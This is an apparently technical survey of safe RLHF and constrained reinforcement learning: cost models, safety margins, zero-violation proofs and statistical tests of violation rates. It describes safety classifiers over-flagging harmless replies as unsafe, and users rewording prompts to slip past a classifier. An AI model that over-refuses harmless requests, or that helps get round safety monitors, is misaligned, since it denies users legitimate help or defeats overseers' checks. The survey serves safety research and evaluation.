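*Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains its cost model only on responses labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. The researchers start from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, retrain its last six layers and add a classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1. They report that the cost model agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time.

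They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words regardless of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says this is unrealistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model scored this harmless reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe, and the new model scored it 0.05. A refusal that called an attack "dangerous and unethical" scored 0.70 with the Safe RLHF model and 0.35 with the new one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such false alarms are.

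Safe/unsafe labels set the cost model's zero point, but where it falls depends on the labelling rule. The researchers label a response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intent. Under this rule, a correct explanation of lock-picking for a locksmith's apprentice is unsafe. A developer who considers that explanation harmless would call the classifier's verdict a false positive, even if the classifier had learned its labels perfectly.

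The word "certifiable" refers to the second half of the method, which replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty weight λ on any average cost above the limit. According to the paper's theorem, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, a weight of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.01. The theorem bounds the classifier's average score, so it does not cover harm that the classifier misses. It also cannot guarantee zero excess, because ε has to be positive. With a limit of zero, the penalty would always apply, because the classifier's scores are always above zero.

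Human evaluators preferred the resulting language model in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods. The method changes both the cost model and the optimiser, so that figure alone does not measure how much the new labels contributed.

A labeller can also grade severity with a written rubric. For example, a vision-language model might score a robot's video 0 for no contact, 0.5 for a light touch and 1 for a collision. These grades give training some warning before the worst outcome, but the average cost then mixes frequency with severity, so ten light touches in 100 episodes give the same average as five collisions. Under a zero limit, the sizes of the nonzero grades no longer matter, only which outcomes score exactly 0.

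### How correct labels can understate the average cost

A cost model can rank and label every episode correctly and still put the average cost on the wrong side of the limit. Suppose the limit is 20, nine episodes cost 15 each, and a tenth costs 100. The true average is 23.5, which is over the limit. A model that gives each of the nine safe episodes a learned cost of −1 and the unsafe one +3 classifies all ten correctly, but its average is −0.6, which is below its limit of zero.

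The tenth episode's learned cost would have to be about +16 to reflect how far the episode exceeds the limit. But raising it above +3 during training would hardly improve the fit, because at +3 the label already contributes less than 0.05 to the loss.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* argues that this pattern is common in control tasks, because one accident often leads to more. A robot that has hit an obstacle tends to stay in trouble, so a few episodes have very high costs. The paper's remedy, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), changes the loss for unsafe episodes to

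−log σ(Ĉ − δ),

where δ is a positive number that the paper calls a dead zone. Training now pushes the cost of an unsafe episode beyond δ and not merely above zero. With δ = 1, the push on an episode at +3 is about two and a half times as strong as before.

The researchers compared PbCRL with a version of PPO-Lagrangian that learns its cost from ordinary Bradley–Terry comparisons and safety labels. A script generated the labels from the simulator's exact costs. The table gives averages over five runs on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Accuracy is the share of episodes that the cost model classifies correctly.

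| Task | Limit | Bradley–Terry: true cost | Bradley–Terry: return | Bradley–Terry: accuracy | PbCRL: true cost | PbCRL: return | PbCRL: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 24.3 | 85% | 18.5 | 23.4 | 87% |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 4.1 | 84% | 34.9 | 3.2 | 86% |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 9.0 | 82% | 37.5 | 8.7 | 80% |

The policy trained with the ordinary model had a true cost 20% to 35% over the limit, although its learned cost had settled close to zero. A developer who saw only the learned cost would have thought the policy met the limit. In Button, the ordinary model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's but led to a much higher true cost, so accuracy was a poor guide to which model would produce the safer policy.

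The errors were smaller in three tasks where robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. With cost limits of 5, the true costs under the ordinary model were between 4.9 and 5.9. In a preliminary test on a 1-billion-parameter language model, PbCRL also did slightly better than Safe RLHF. A separate language model rated PbCRL's responses as more harmless than the starting model's in 82.1% of comparisons, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

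The paper proves that the dead zone gives every unsafe episode a higher learned cost than the ordinary loss would after the same number of training steps. The proof considers only the safety loss and assumes each episode's cost can change independently, whereas a neural network's predictions change together. It also doesn't show that the learned costs take the right shape, since adding the same constant to every unsafe episode's cost would satisfy the theorem.

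Raising δ makes the policy safer but lowers its return. On Goal, the true cost was 28.1 with no dead zone, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2, while the return fell from 24.6 to 23.4 and 22.5. Choosing δ from such results requires knowing the true cost. PbCRL therefore adds 2,000 labels during training to the 18,000 collected beforehand, and adjusts δ until the share of episodes the model classifies as unsafe matches the labeller's. Without this second stage, the costs on Goal and Push were 22.7 and 37.5, both above their limits.

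### Lowering the limit by hand

A simpler remedy is to keep the ordinary cost model and tighten the limit. The researchers tried this on Goal, where the true limit is 20, by training with limits of 18, 15 and 10. Each reduction made the policy safer, but the trade-off between reward and safety was worse than with PbCRL.

In the earlier example, the first policy has nine episodes that cost 15 and one that costs 100, so its true average is 23.5 and its learned average is −0.6. A second policy that costs 19 in every episode meets the limit of 20, but the model might give each of those episodes a learned cost of −0.2, because 19 is closer to the limit than 15. The policy that breaks the limit would then have a lower learned average than the one that meets it, so no limit on the learned average could allow the second policy and exclude the first.

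The paper also objects that a developer does not know how far to lower the limit when it exists only in the labellers' judgements. This is a fair point, but the developer has the same difficulty choosing δ until new labels arrive. The comparison covers only one task, and a tighter limit could work better where unsafe episodes are all about equally bad.

### Finding the step at fault

Robots often run for hundreds of steps, and labelling each one is slow. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), which learns from labels on longer segments of an episode. The labeller marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and the cost model then has to infer which steps were unsafe. RLSF became a standard comparison for later work, including PbCRL.

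Multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is safe gives an estimate for the whole segment, but it makes training unstable on long segments because the product is tiny. Even if each of 500 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is only 0.7%.

RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. This introduces errors in one direction only. An unsafe step always gets an unsafe label, but a safe step also gets one if something else in its segment was unsafe. With enough data, the classifier's estimate that a step is safe approaches

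(times it appears in safe segments)/(times it appears in all segments),

and the step gets a cost of 1 if this falls below one half.

The learned costs therefore depend heavily on segment length. Suppose each step has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe. If a safe step is in a 10-step segment, the other nine steps are all safe 63% of the time, so safe steps usually appear in safe segments and correctly get a cost of 0. In a 20-step segment, the other 19 are all safe only 38% of the time, so safe steps usually appear in unsafe segments. Every safe step then gets a cost of 1, and no policy can meet a zero limit. Real violations tend to cluster, which leaves more segments entirely safe, so longer segments can still work.

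Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy which meets the limit under this learned cost also meets it under the true one, because the learned cost is never lower than the true cost. The proof assumes correct labels and enough data about every state, so the guarantee can fail when labellers miss unsafe behaviour. With one-step segments, the rule amounts to a majority vote among the labels for that step. A dangerous manoeuvre that labellers wrongly pass 20% of the time is still marked unsafe, but one they pass 60% of the time gets a cost of zero, and collecting more labels from the same people makes that error more certain.

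### What "near zero" meant in RLSF's tests

Chirra and colleagues set a cost limit of zero in seven tasks and gave one label per episode. For six of these tasks, the table compares RLSF, averaged over six runs, with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian trained on the exact cost.

| Task | RLSF: violations per 1,000 steps | Exact cost: violations per 1,000 steps | RLSF: return | Exact cost: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
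| Point Circle | 19 | 4 | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| Car Circle | 5.4 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 0.1 | 39 | 16.1 | 22.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.6 | 4.2 | 2,113 | 2,787 |
| Hopper | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1,409 | 1,705 |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2,783 | 2,947 |

RLSF did not reach zero violations in any of these six tasks. The paper treats all methods with fewer than 10 violations per 1,000 steps as equally safe, which could allow nine violations in a 1,000-step episode. In four tasks, the policy trained on the learned cost was still safer than the one trained on the exact cost, probably because the overestimate acted as a safety margin. The lower returns fit that explanation.

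A script with access to the exact cost supplied all the labels, and the exact cost also determined the violation counts. The results therefore show how well RLSF works with long segments, but they don't test it with incorrect labels.

For the navigation and pushing tasks, where contact with an obstacle can be very brief, the researchers resorted to labelling every step. RLSF then earned a return of 24.7 on the Goal task with a cost of 35.1, under a limit of 40. The PbCRL researchers later ran RLSF on Goal with labels for whole episodes and a limit of 20. Its return was only 5.8, and its learned cost was 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2. The two set-ups differ in their limits and other details, but an overestimate this large would explain most of the lost reward.

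Chirra and colleagues also raised the limit in Car Circle to offset the overestimate, and this improved performance. The guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, and nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance.

### Learning from a hidden limit

Some behaviour is acceptable in small amounts, such as leaving a lane briefly to avoid a pothole. A labeller may be able to say whether a drive was acceptable but not what the cost or the limit is. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) train a policy from such verdicts alone. At regular checkpoints, the labeller says whether the episode has stayed within bounds so far, and later behaviour cannot undo a violation.

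Their cost model processes the episode in order and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the episode is still acceptable. For example, factors of 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98 give a probability of 0.48. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so these four steps cost 0.01, 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02, with the third accounting for most of the total. A step that is equally common in acceptable and unacceptable episodes gets a factor near 1, even if it was part of a violation.

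The aim is for at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable. Constrained algorithms need costs that add up, so Low and colleagues limit the average total cost to −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This limit is stricter than the original aim. If the model gives acceptable episodes a probability close to 1 and unacceptable ones 0.01, the original aim allows about 10% of episodes to be unacceptable, while the cost limit allows only about 2.3%.

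A target of 100% acceptable episodes would set the limit to −log 1 = 0. No policy could meet it, because the model gives every step a cost slightly above zero. The strictest target the researchers tried was 99%, which did not make the policies consistently safer than 90% did. With a target of 50%, the average cost exceeded the hidden limit in all four test tasks.

In the main experiments, an episode was acceptable if its total cost stayed within a hidden limit of 25. With TraCeS, the average cost per episode over eight runs was below 25 in all 12 tasks. With a simpler model, which estimates a cost for each step and a separate limit, the average was above 25 in seven tasks. Like pairwise comparisons, the simpler model can't determine where zero cost lies, because adding 10 to both the estimated limit and every episode's total cost changes none of its predictions. The tables report average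 cost, not the share of acceptable episodes, so they don't show directly whether TraCeS reached its 90% target. In one task, for example, the average was 24.7, but many episodes could have exceeded 25.

Low and colleagues also trained RLSF on labels from the same checkpoints. It stayed under the limit in seven of eight tasks, usually by a wide margin, but its cost averaged 33.8 in the other. RLSF's guarantee does not apply here, because an acceptable stretch may contain several unsafe steps, which RLSF then labels safe.

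Both methods choose which episodes to send for labelling, because training leads the policy into behaviour that is missing from the cost model's data. RLSF picks episodes with enough unfamiliar states. TraCeS picks those whose estimated total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. When 1,000 labelled episodes were chosen at random instead, the cost ended above the limit in two of the 12 tasks. Neither rule is likely to pick out a familiar violation that the cost model classifies as safe with high confidence, and training against a classifier tends to leave violations of this kind.

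### Random label errors

To test the effect of wrong labels, Low and colleagues reversed each checkpoint label with a fixed probability. They again used 1,000 labelled episodes and a hidden limit of 25. The table shows the average true cost of the trained policies.

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
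| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

With up to 10% of labels wrong, cost stayed near or below the limit in three of the four tasks. In Hopper, cost was already 36% over the limit with 5% of labels wrong, although Low and colleagues conclude that it stays "near or below" the limit in all four tasks. With 20% of labels wrong, cost exceeded the limit in three of the four tasks and was almost twice the limit in Hopper.

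Results also varied more between runs as label errors increased, which the averages do not show. In Hopper, the standard deviation across runs rose from 4.7 with correct labels to 55.2 with 20% wrong. In Ant, with 20% wrong, the average was 17.2 and the standard deviation was 18.9, so individual runs may well have exceeded 25 even though the average was below it. A developer who trains only one policy cannot count on getting the average result.

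Label errors can also make TraCeS too cautious. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfectly safe episode is labeled "acceptable" 90% of the time, so a well-calibrated model would give it a probability of 0.9 and a cost of −log 0.9, which uses up the allowance of 0.105. If 20% are wrong, a perfectly safe episode would have a cost of 0.22, and no policy could meet the limit. This may partly explain why the return in AntRun fell from 494 with correct labels to 364 with 10% wrong and 310 with 20% wrong. The researchers instead suggest that noise widens the gap between their 90% target and the stricter limit they impose. Both explanations predict more caution, so neither explains the Hopper result.

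The PbCRL paper also tests label errors, but it measures their effect on the cost model rather than the policy. It uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the learned costs would have to move for their distribution to match the true one, so lower is better.

| Wrong labels | Goal: PbCRL | Goal: Bradley–Terry | Driving: PbCRL | Driving: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
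| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, PbCRL's advantage shrank as label errors increased and disappeared at a 30% error rate. In the driving task, where a car had to get past a blocked road, there was hardly any difference at any noise level. The distance doesn't show whether a model errs towards danger or caution. With correct labels on Goal, the ordinary comparison model had a distance of 42.7 and its policy broke the limit, while RLSF had a distance of 68.1 and its policy was far too cautious. The table therefore can't show whether a policy trained on noisy labels would meet its limit.

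### Errors that people make

Reversing labels at random is a gentle test in one respect, because random errors on similar cases partly cancel out. In TraCeS, Ant and Hopper episodes last 1,000 steps and have a label every 20 steps, so each episode has 50 labels. With 5% of labels wrong, 92% of episodes contain at least one error. Many of these errors are also easy to spot because they produce an impossible sequence, such as "out of bounds" followed by "within bounds", which a developer could correct or discard.

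Human errors are often less random. A labeller who doesn't recognise a certain kind of danger will label it safe every time. The labels are then consistent, and the cost model learns to treat that danger as safe.

Low and colleagues ran a small study with a human annotator. A simulated two-legged runner had to stay upright for 150 steps, and the annotator marked each episode for whether the runner fell. There was no other reward. They trained each method three times, with 100 labelled episodes per run. The annotator then judged 10 new episodes from each run without knowing which method had produced them. The runner stayed upright in 20 of 30 episodes with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the simpler model.

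With so few episodes, the difference between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be due to chance. Even the best method failed in a third of its test episodes, although falls are easy to see and avoiding them was the only objective. The study used human annotation for both training labels and evaluation, so it could not reveal a kind of failure that the annotator consistently overlooked.

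## Safety margins and statistical tests

A developer who expects training to overshoot a limit d can train against a stricter limit, d − κ, where κ is the margin. If d is 0.05 and the final cost might exceed the training limit by up to 0.01, a training limit of 0.04 is strict enough.

The margin has to cover every source of error, including errors in the cost model. For a learned cost, Shmueli and Shperberg's condition sets κ to a bound on the gap between predicted and real cost. A margin cannot correct a cost model that ranks policies in the wrong order, which may be why lowering the limit by hand worked less well than PbCRL.

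### What a margin costs in reward

Suppose some policy has a slack of φ, meaning its cost is φ below the limit d. A mixture that follows this policy in a share κ/φ of episodes, and the best policy within the limit in the rest, has a cost of at most d − κ, so it meets the limit with a margin of κ. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the mixture's return is at most κ/φ below the best policy's. A margin of 0.01 therefore lowers the best achievable return by at most 0.25 when the slack is 0.04, and by at most 0.5 when the slack is 0.02.

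Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this bound to prove a zero-violation theorem. Their algorithm finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. Without a margin, the policy's cost may exceed the limit by up to ε, but a margin slightly larger than the expected error removes this excess and still keeps the reward within ε. The margin halves each time the amount of data quadruples. The data required grows as 1/ε², whereas the earlier method they compare with needed 1/ε⁵, so making ε ten times smaller takes 100 times as much data instead of 100,000 times.

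"Zero violation" here means that the expected cost, averaged over training runs as well as episodes, stays within the limit, so a single run can still exceed it. The algorithm needs a simulator that can produce the next state from any chosen state and action.

In simulations of a queue, the constraint ended slightly violated without a margin and satisfied with one, while the reward was similar.

### Meeting the limit in every training episode

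Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, keep every policy used in training within the limit, with a probability the designer chooses. Their learner starts with a known strictly safe policy and its cost. It then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the cost of each action from past episodes, and add a safety allowance that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the learner has tried that action.
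2. Find the policies whose total cost, with these allowances, is within the limit.
3. Among them, run the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate, which favours actions that the learner has rarely tried.

The learner repeats the safe policy until the allowances are so small that the policy's cost, with the allowances added, falls below the midpoint between its real cost and the limit. Halving the gap between the real cost and the limit therefore makes this first phase about four times as long.

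The phase can be extremely long. Take a task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, in which each step costs at most 1 and the safe policy's slack is 1. If the safe policy visits the same states in every episode and the designer wants 95% confidence over a billion episodes, the formula keeps the learner on that policy for nearly 600 million episodes.

The slack also appears in the bound on regret, the total reward lost while learning. The table gives the bound's main term for this method and two successors, as Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) report it in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. The table omits constants and logarithms.

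| Method | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues, 2021) | H³ × S^1.5 × √(AK) / slack |
| DOPE (2022) | H³ × S × √(AK) / slack |
| DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues, 2024) | H^2.5 × S × √(AK) / slack |

With 100 steps and 100 states, each new method lowers the bound tenfold. DOPE accounts for errors in predicting the next state by assuming that a mistake could change the future cost by as much as H. DOPE+ uses the variance of future costs instead, which reduces the coefficient on the prediction uncertainty from 2H to 8√H.

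That is an improvement only in episodes of more than 16 steps, and DOPE+ adds other terms with very large constants. In the small task above, one of these terms stays above 0.05 per step until the learner has tried an action several trillion times. Anyone using these methods would have to shrink the allowances, and the proofs would then no longer apply.

All three methods require a known safe policy because the learner starts with no data to identify one. If Liu and colleagues' learner knows that a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but not the policy itself, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the total lets cautious episodes offset unsafe ones.

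### Learning safely from human comparisons

These methods need numerical costs, but people usually give judgements. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of judgement: which of two responses is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a response is acceptable. Its method makes small random changes to the policy to find out which ones help, and the changed policies must also be safe.

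The method estimates how far the policy is inside its limit from the share of evaluators who call its responses acceptable. Under the usual logistic model, a share of 73% corresponds to a distance of about 1. It then subtracts an allowance for error and maximises

reward + η × log(distance inside the limit),

where η is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls without bound as the distance approaches zero. The push away from the limit is proportional to η/distance, so with η = 0.1 it is 0.1 at a distance of 1 and 10 at a distance of 0.01. The method also keeps each update small enough that the distance never shrinks by more than half.

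Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the method runs meets the limit, including the randomly changed ones. The proof assumes a starting policy with known slack and evaluators whose answers follow a known formula. If most evaluators overlook a danger, the estimated distance is too large and the guarantee does not cover that danger. The limit applies only to each policy's average, so individual responses can still be harmful.

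In a small artificial task, about two thirds of the policies from a standard multiplier method broke a limit during training, while none from the new method did. The researchers then trained eight parameters attached to a 3-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Policies over the limit during training | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 2.39 |
| New method | 0% | 2.74 |
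| Multiplier method | 43.5% | 2.94 |

The judgements were simulated from the scores of the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. With 256 evaluators per question over 300 updates, the settings imply about 157 million judgements per run. In theory, halving the permitted gap in reward multiplies that number by about 256. The method is therefore far from practical with real annotators.

### No room below a limit of zero

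When costs are never negative, a limit of zero leaves no room to subtract a margin. The theorems of Liu and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a limit above zero. Chen and colleagues' method takes the logarithm of the distance to the limit, which would be undefined here because even a perfectly safe policy would be at a distance of zero.

The limit can be tiny as long as it is positive, but the slack can be no larger than the limit. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 can therefore raise the regret bounds at least tenfold and make the learner's first phase a hundred times longer.

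The zero limit in Bai and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this, because their costs can be negative. In one of their experiments, however, an agent crosses a grid by either a short route through a forbidden cell or a longer safe one. The forbidden cell incurs a penalty of 1 and everything else incurs none, so no policy has any slack and the theorem does not apply. Bai and colleagues still report that a margin improved safety considerably. The stricter limit set by the margin is impossible to meet, so it probably acts as a constant extra penalty, much as negative limits did in AutoCost.

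A developer who trains a policy with a limit of zero violations, but only needs a violation rate below 1%, is in effect using a margin of 1%. The developer can then test whether the policy meets the 1% requirement.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a policy completes n independent test cases without a violation. If its true violation rate is v, the chance of this result is (1 − v)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for v gives approximately

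v = 3/n,

because −ln(0.05) is about 3. With 1,000 clean cases, the 95% upper bound is 0.3%. A policy with a higher rate than this would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

If the judge misses some violations, the test bounds only the rate of violations the judge detects. The bound on all violations becomes 3/(n × detection rate), provided the judge never flags safe cases. Han's judge caught 72% of the responses that the annotator considered harmful, which would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.42%.

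| Cases with no violation found | Bound with a perfect judge | Bound with 72% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.42% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.042% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.0042% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00042% |

No number of cases brings the bound to zero.

The detection rate has to apply to the policy under test. Training a policy against a classifier can lower the classifier's detection rate, and a rate of 20% would raise the bound for 1,000 cases to 1.5%. If the classifier misses every violation of some kind, a clean result provides no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

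If the judge also raises a few false alarms, people can review its flags and discard the mistaken ones. The upper bound is about 3/n if they confirm no violations, 4.7/n if they confirm one, and 6.3/n if they confirm two.

The test cases must also be independent and resemble those that the policy will face. A thousand rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than a thousand separate questions. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a developer tests 20 policies that each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

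### Correcting a measured rate with human labels

When a test does find violations, a developer can estimate the true rate by combining many classifier verdicts with a few human labels:

true rate ≈ (share flagged in a large sample) + (average of human label − classifier verdict in a small random sample),

where both the label and the verdict are 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The second term estimates the classifier's bias with the sign reversed.

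Suppose the classifier flags 10% of 10,000 responses. People label another 400, chosen at random, and find 6 violations that the classifier missed and 4 false alarms. The correction is (6 − 4)/400, or 0.5 percentage points, so the estimated violation rate is 10.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly ±1.7 points. The interval would be about ±3 points using the 400 human labels alone.

This works because the classifier and the annotators disagreed on only 10 responses, while about 42 were unsafe. When violations are rare and the classifier misses many of them, it adds little precision, and most of the evidence has to come from human labels.

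It is then more efficient to label every flagged response and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the classifier flags 100 of 10,000 responses and people confirm that 70 of them are violations. They also label a random 1,000 of the 9,900 passed responses and find no violations. At 95% confidence, no more than about 0.3% of the passed responses, or about 30, are unsafe. The violation rate across all 10,000 responses is therefore between 0.7% and about 1%.

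The Rogan–Gladen formula needs no new labels if the classifier's error rates are already known, but uncertainty in those rates can dominate the result. Suppose the classifier flags 6% of 10,000 responses. Its estimated false-positive rate is 5%, based on 400 safe examples, and its estimated detection rate is 90%, based on 100 unsafe ones. The formula then gives a corrected unsafe rate of 1.2%.

| What the interval accounts for | 95% interval for the true rate |
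|---|---|
| Only the sample of 10,000 | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| Uncertainty in the error rates as well | 0 to 3.7% |

Almost all of the interval's extra width comes from the false-positive rate, whose standard error is 1.1 points. Running the classifier on more responses would not reduce that error. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 47,500 labelled safe examples. Labelling new responses from the current policy would also avoid relying on old error rates.

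### A safety test for the trained language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) combines a margin with a test. Its method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Train a reward model and a cost model on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmfulness.
2. Divide the prompts into a training set and a set reserved for the final test.
3. Train a candidate to maximise reward while keeping an inflated estimate of its average cost below the limit.
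4. Generate the candidate's responses to the reserved prompts and calculate a 95% or other chosen upper bound on their average cost.
5. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the previous model.

The estimate in step 3 is the average cost plus K standard deviations, where K depends on the batch size, the number of reserved prompts and the confidence level. The estimate includes this margin because training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts, so the version that looks safest on them may do so only by chance.

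The bound in step 4 is

average + t × (standard deviation)/√n,

where n is the number of reserved prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.28. With a standard deviation of 10 and 4,000 prompts, the second term is 0.2, so the candidate needs an average cost of −0.2 or lower to meet a limit of zero. With batches of 64, the training constraint would demand an average of about −6.9, which gives the candidate a good chance of passing.

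If the permitted failure probability is 10%, the theorem guarantees that the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most 10%. This mistake can happen only if the upper bound falls below the true average, which happens at most 10% of the time. The proof counts "No Solution Found" as safe. It also assumes that the prompts are independent and that the sample average is normally distributed, a reasonable approximation in large samples.

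The researchers' main check of this guarantee was to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times with a limit of zero. Every candidate passed the test and met the limit on a separate large dataset. By the 3/n rule, 30 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, which is the bound the theorem guarantees.

With one training run per limit on a 3-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46% of comparisons and less harmless in 29%. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

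The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score, not to actual harm. Very safe responses can offset harmful ones, and a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe lowers the average. The zero point of the scores is also arbitrary, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe/unsafe labels used in Safe RLHF. Adding a constant to every score could therefore turn a pass into a failure.

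A developer could run the final test on human safe/unsafe labels instead, but would need a different bound. If none of the n labelled responses were unsafe, the labels would have a standard deviation of zero, and the t-test would give an upper bound of zero for any n, whereas the correct bound is about 3/n.

### Testing the classifier on reserved data

In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) test the safety classifier instead of the finished policy. Their system chooses the best action whose probability of violating a constraint is below a user-set threshold, such as 1%. To estimate that probability, the system uses reserved labelled examples to measure how often the classifier gives each output on safe and unsafe cases. It then uses Bayes' rule to convert those rates into the probability that a case with a given output is unsafe.

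In the report's first example, the classifier passed 875 responses, of which 20 were unsafe. A response that passes therefore still has a 2.3% chance of being harmful, which is too high for a 1% threshold. This calculation depends on the share of responses that are unsafe, which the user has to supply. If that share were 30% instead of 10%, the chance of harm after a pass would be 8.3%.

The system also trains the classifier on the reserved examples, so the classifier may do better on them than on new cases. Kim and colleagues compensate by checking whether a small change in the classifier's scores would change its classification. For instance, they count an unsafe example as a possible miss if it scores 0.503 for "harmful" and 0.497 for "harmless". This gives an upper bound on the probability of harm.

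The proof requires the allowed change in scores to meet a threshold that depends on how well the reserved examples cover the possible inputs and how sharply the classifier's scores can change between similar inputs. It also requires the reserved examples to resemble the inputs in use and to be labeled correctly. These conditions are hard to meet for language, where changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous.

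With more reserved data, the allowed change can be smaller and the system can be less cautious. Kim and colleagues call this relationship the first scaling law in AI safety.

Their claim of "up to 140×" better safety compares their system with earlier methods at similar performance. They list gains of up to 28, 140 and 3 times for production planning, reinforcement learning and language generation, so the 140 appears to come from reinforcement learning, and the gain for language was far smaller. The largest gains came at extremely low safety thresholds, where ratios can be unreliable. For example, if one method caused 140 violations and the other caused 1, the second could plausibly average 5 in repeated tests, which would reduce the ratio to 28.

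### When users or inputs change

A statistical guarantee covers only inputs like those in the test. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that harmful prompts may become more common after deployment and that users may reword requests to avoid detection. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of prompts written to provoke harm. If the share of provoking prompts rises from zero to 5%, the violation rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, even though the model has not changed.

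A developer can keep testing. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a weekly sample of 300 will contain at least one violation 95% of the time, but the developer learns of the problem only after some harm has occurred. Frequent testing also increases the chance that some result is misleading. To keep 95% confidence across 52 weekly tests, the upper bound on the violation rate after a week with no observed violations has to rise from about 3/n to 7/n, where n is the weekly sample size.

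Another reply is to switch to a cautious fallback policy before the limit is reached. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, propose a method called SOOPER that does this while a robot learns. Before each action, it adds up

(cost so far) + (pessimistic estimate of future cost if the robot takes this action and then follows the fallback).

If the cost so far plus the estimated future cost is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback. For example, with a limit of 5, a cost so far of 3 and an estimated future cost of 2.5, the total is 5.5, so the robot switches to the fallback.

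The estimate of future cost includes a penalty for uncertainty, which is larger in unfamiliar situations and makes the fallback take over sooner. SOOPER trains the main policy in a learned simulator where an episode ends whenever the fallback would take over. The policy then receives only the reward that the fallback is expected to earn, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback when a better safe option exists.

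Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. They assume a fallback that is safe under every plausible model of the environment and a reliable measure of the simulator's uncertainty. They report that SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than earlier methods in simulation, and they also tested it on a real robot.

If the limit is zero, the total can never be below it, so the fallback would choose every action. The robot would be only as safe as the fallback and would never use what it had learned.

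For a language model, the obvious fallback is to refuse whenever a classifier flags a draft response. In the report's first example, for every thousand responses, this would reduce the number of unsafe ones from 100 to 20 and replace 45 safe ones with refusals. The classifier passes the remaining 20 unsafe responses, so the fallback never activates for them. If users learn which wordings get past the classifier, the number of unsafe responses will grow, and the developer will need new human labels to detect the increase.
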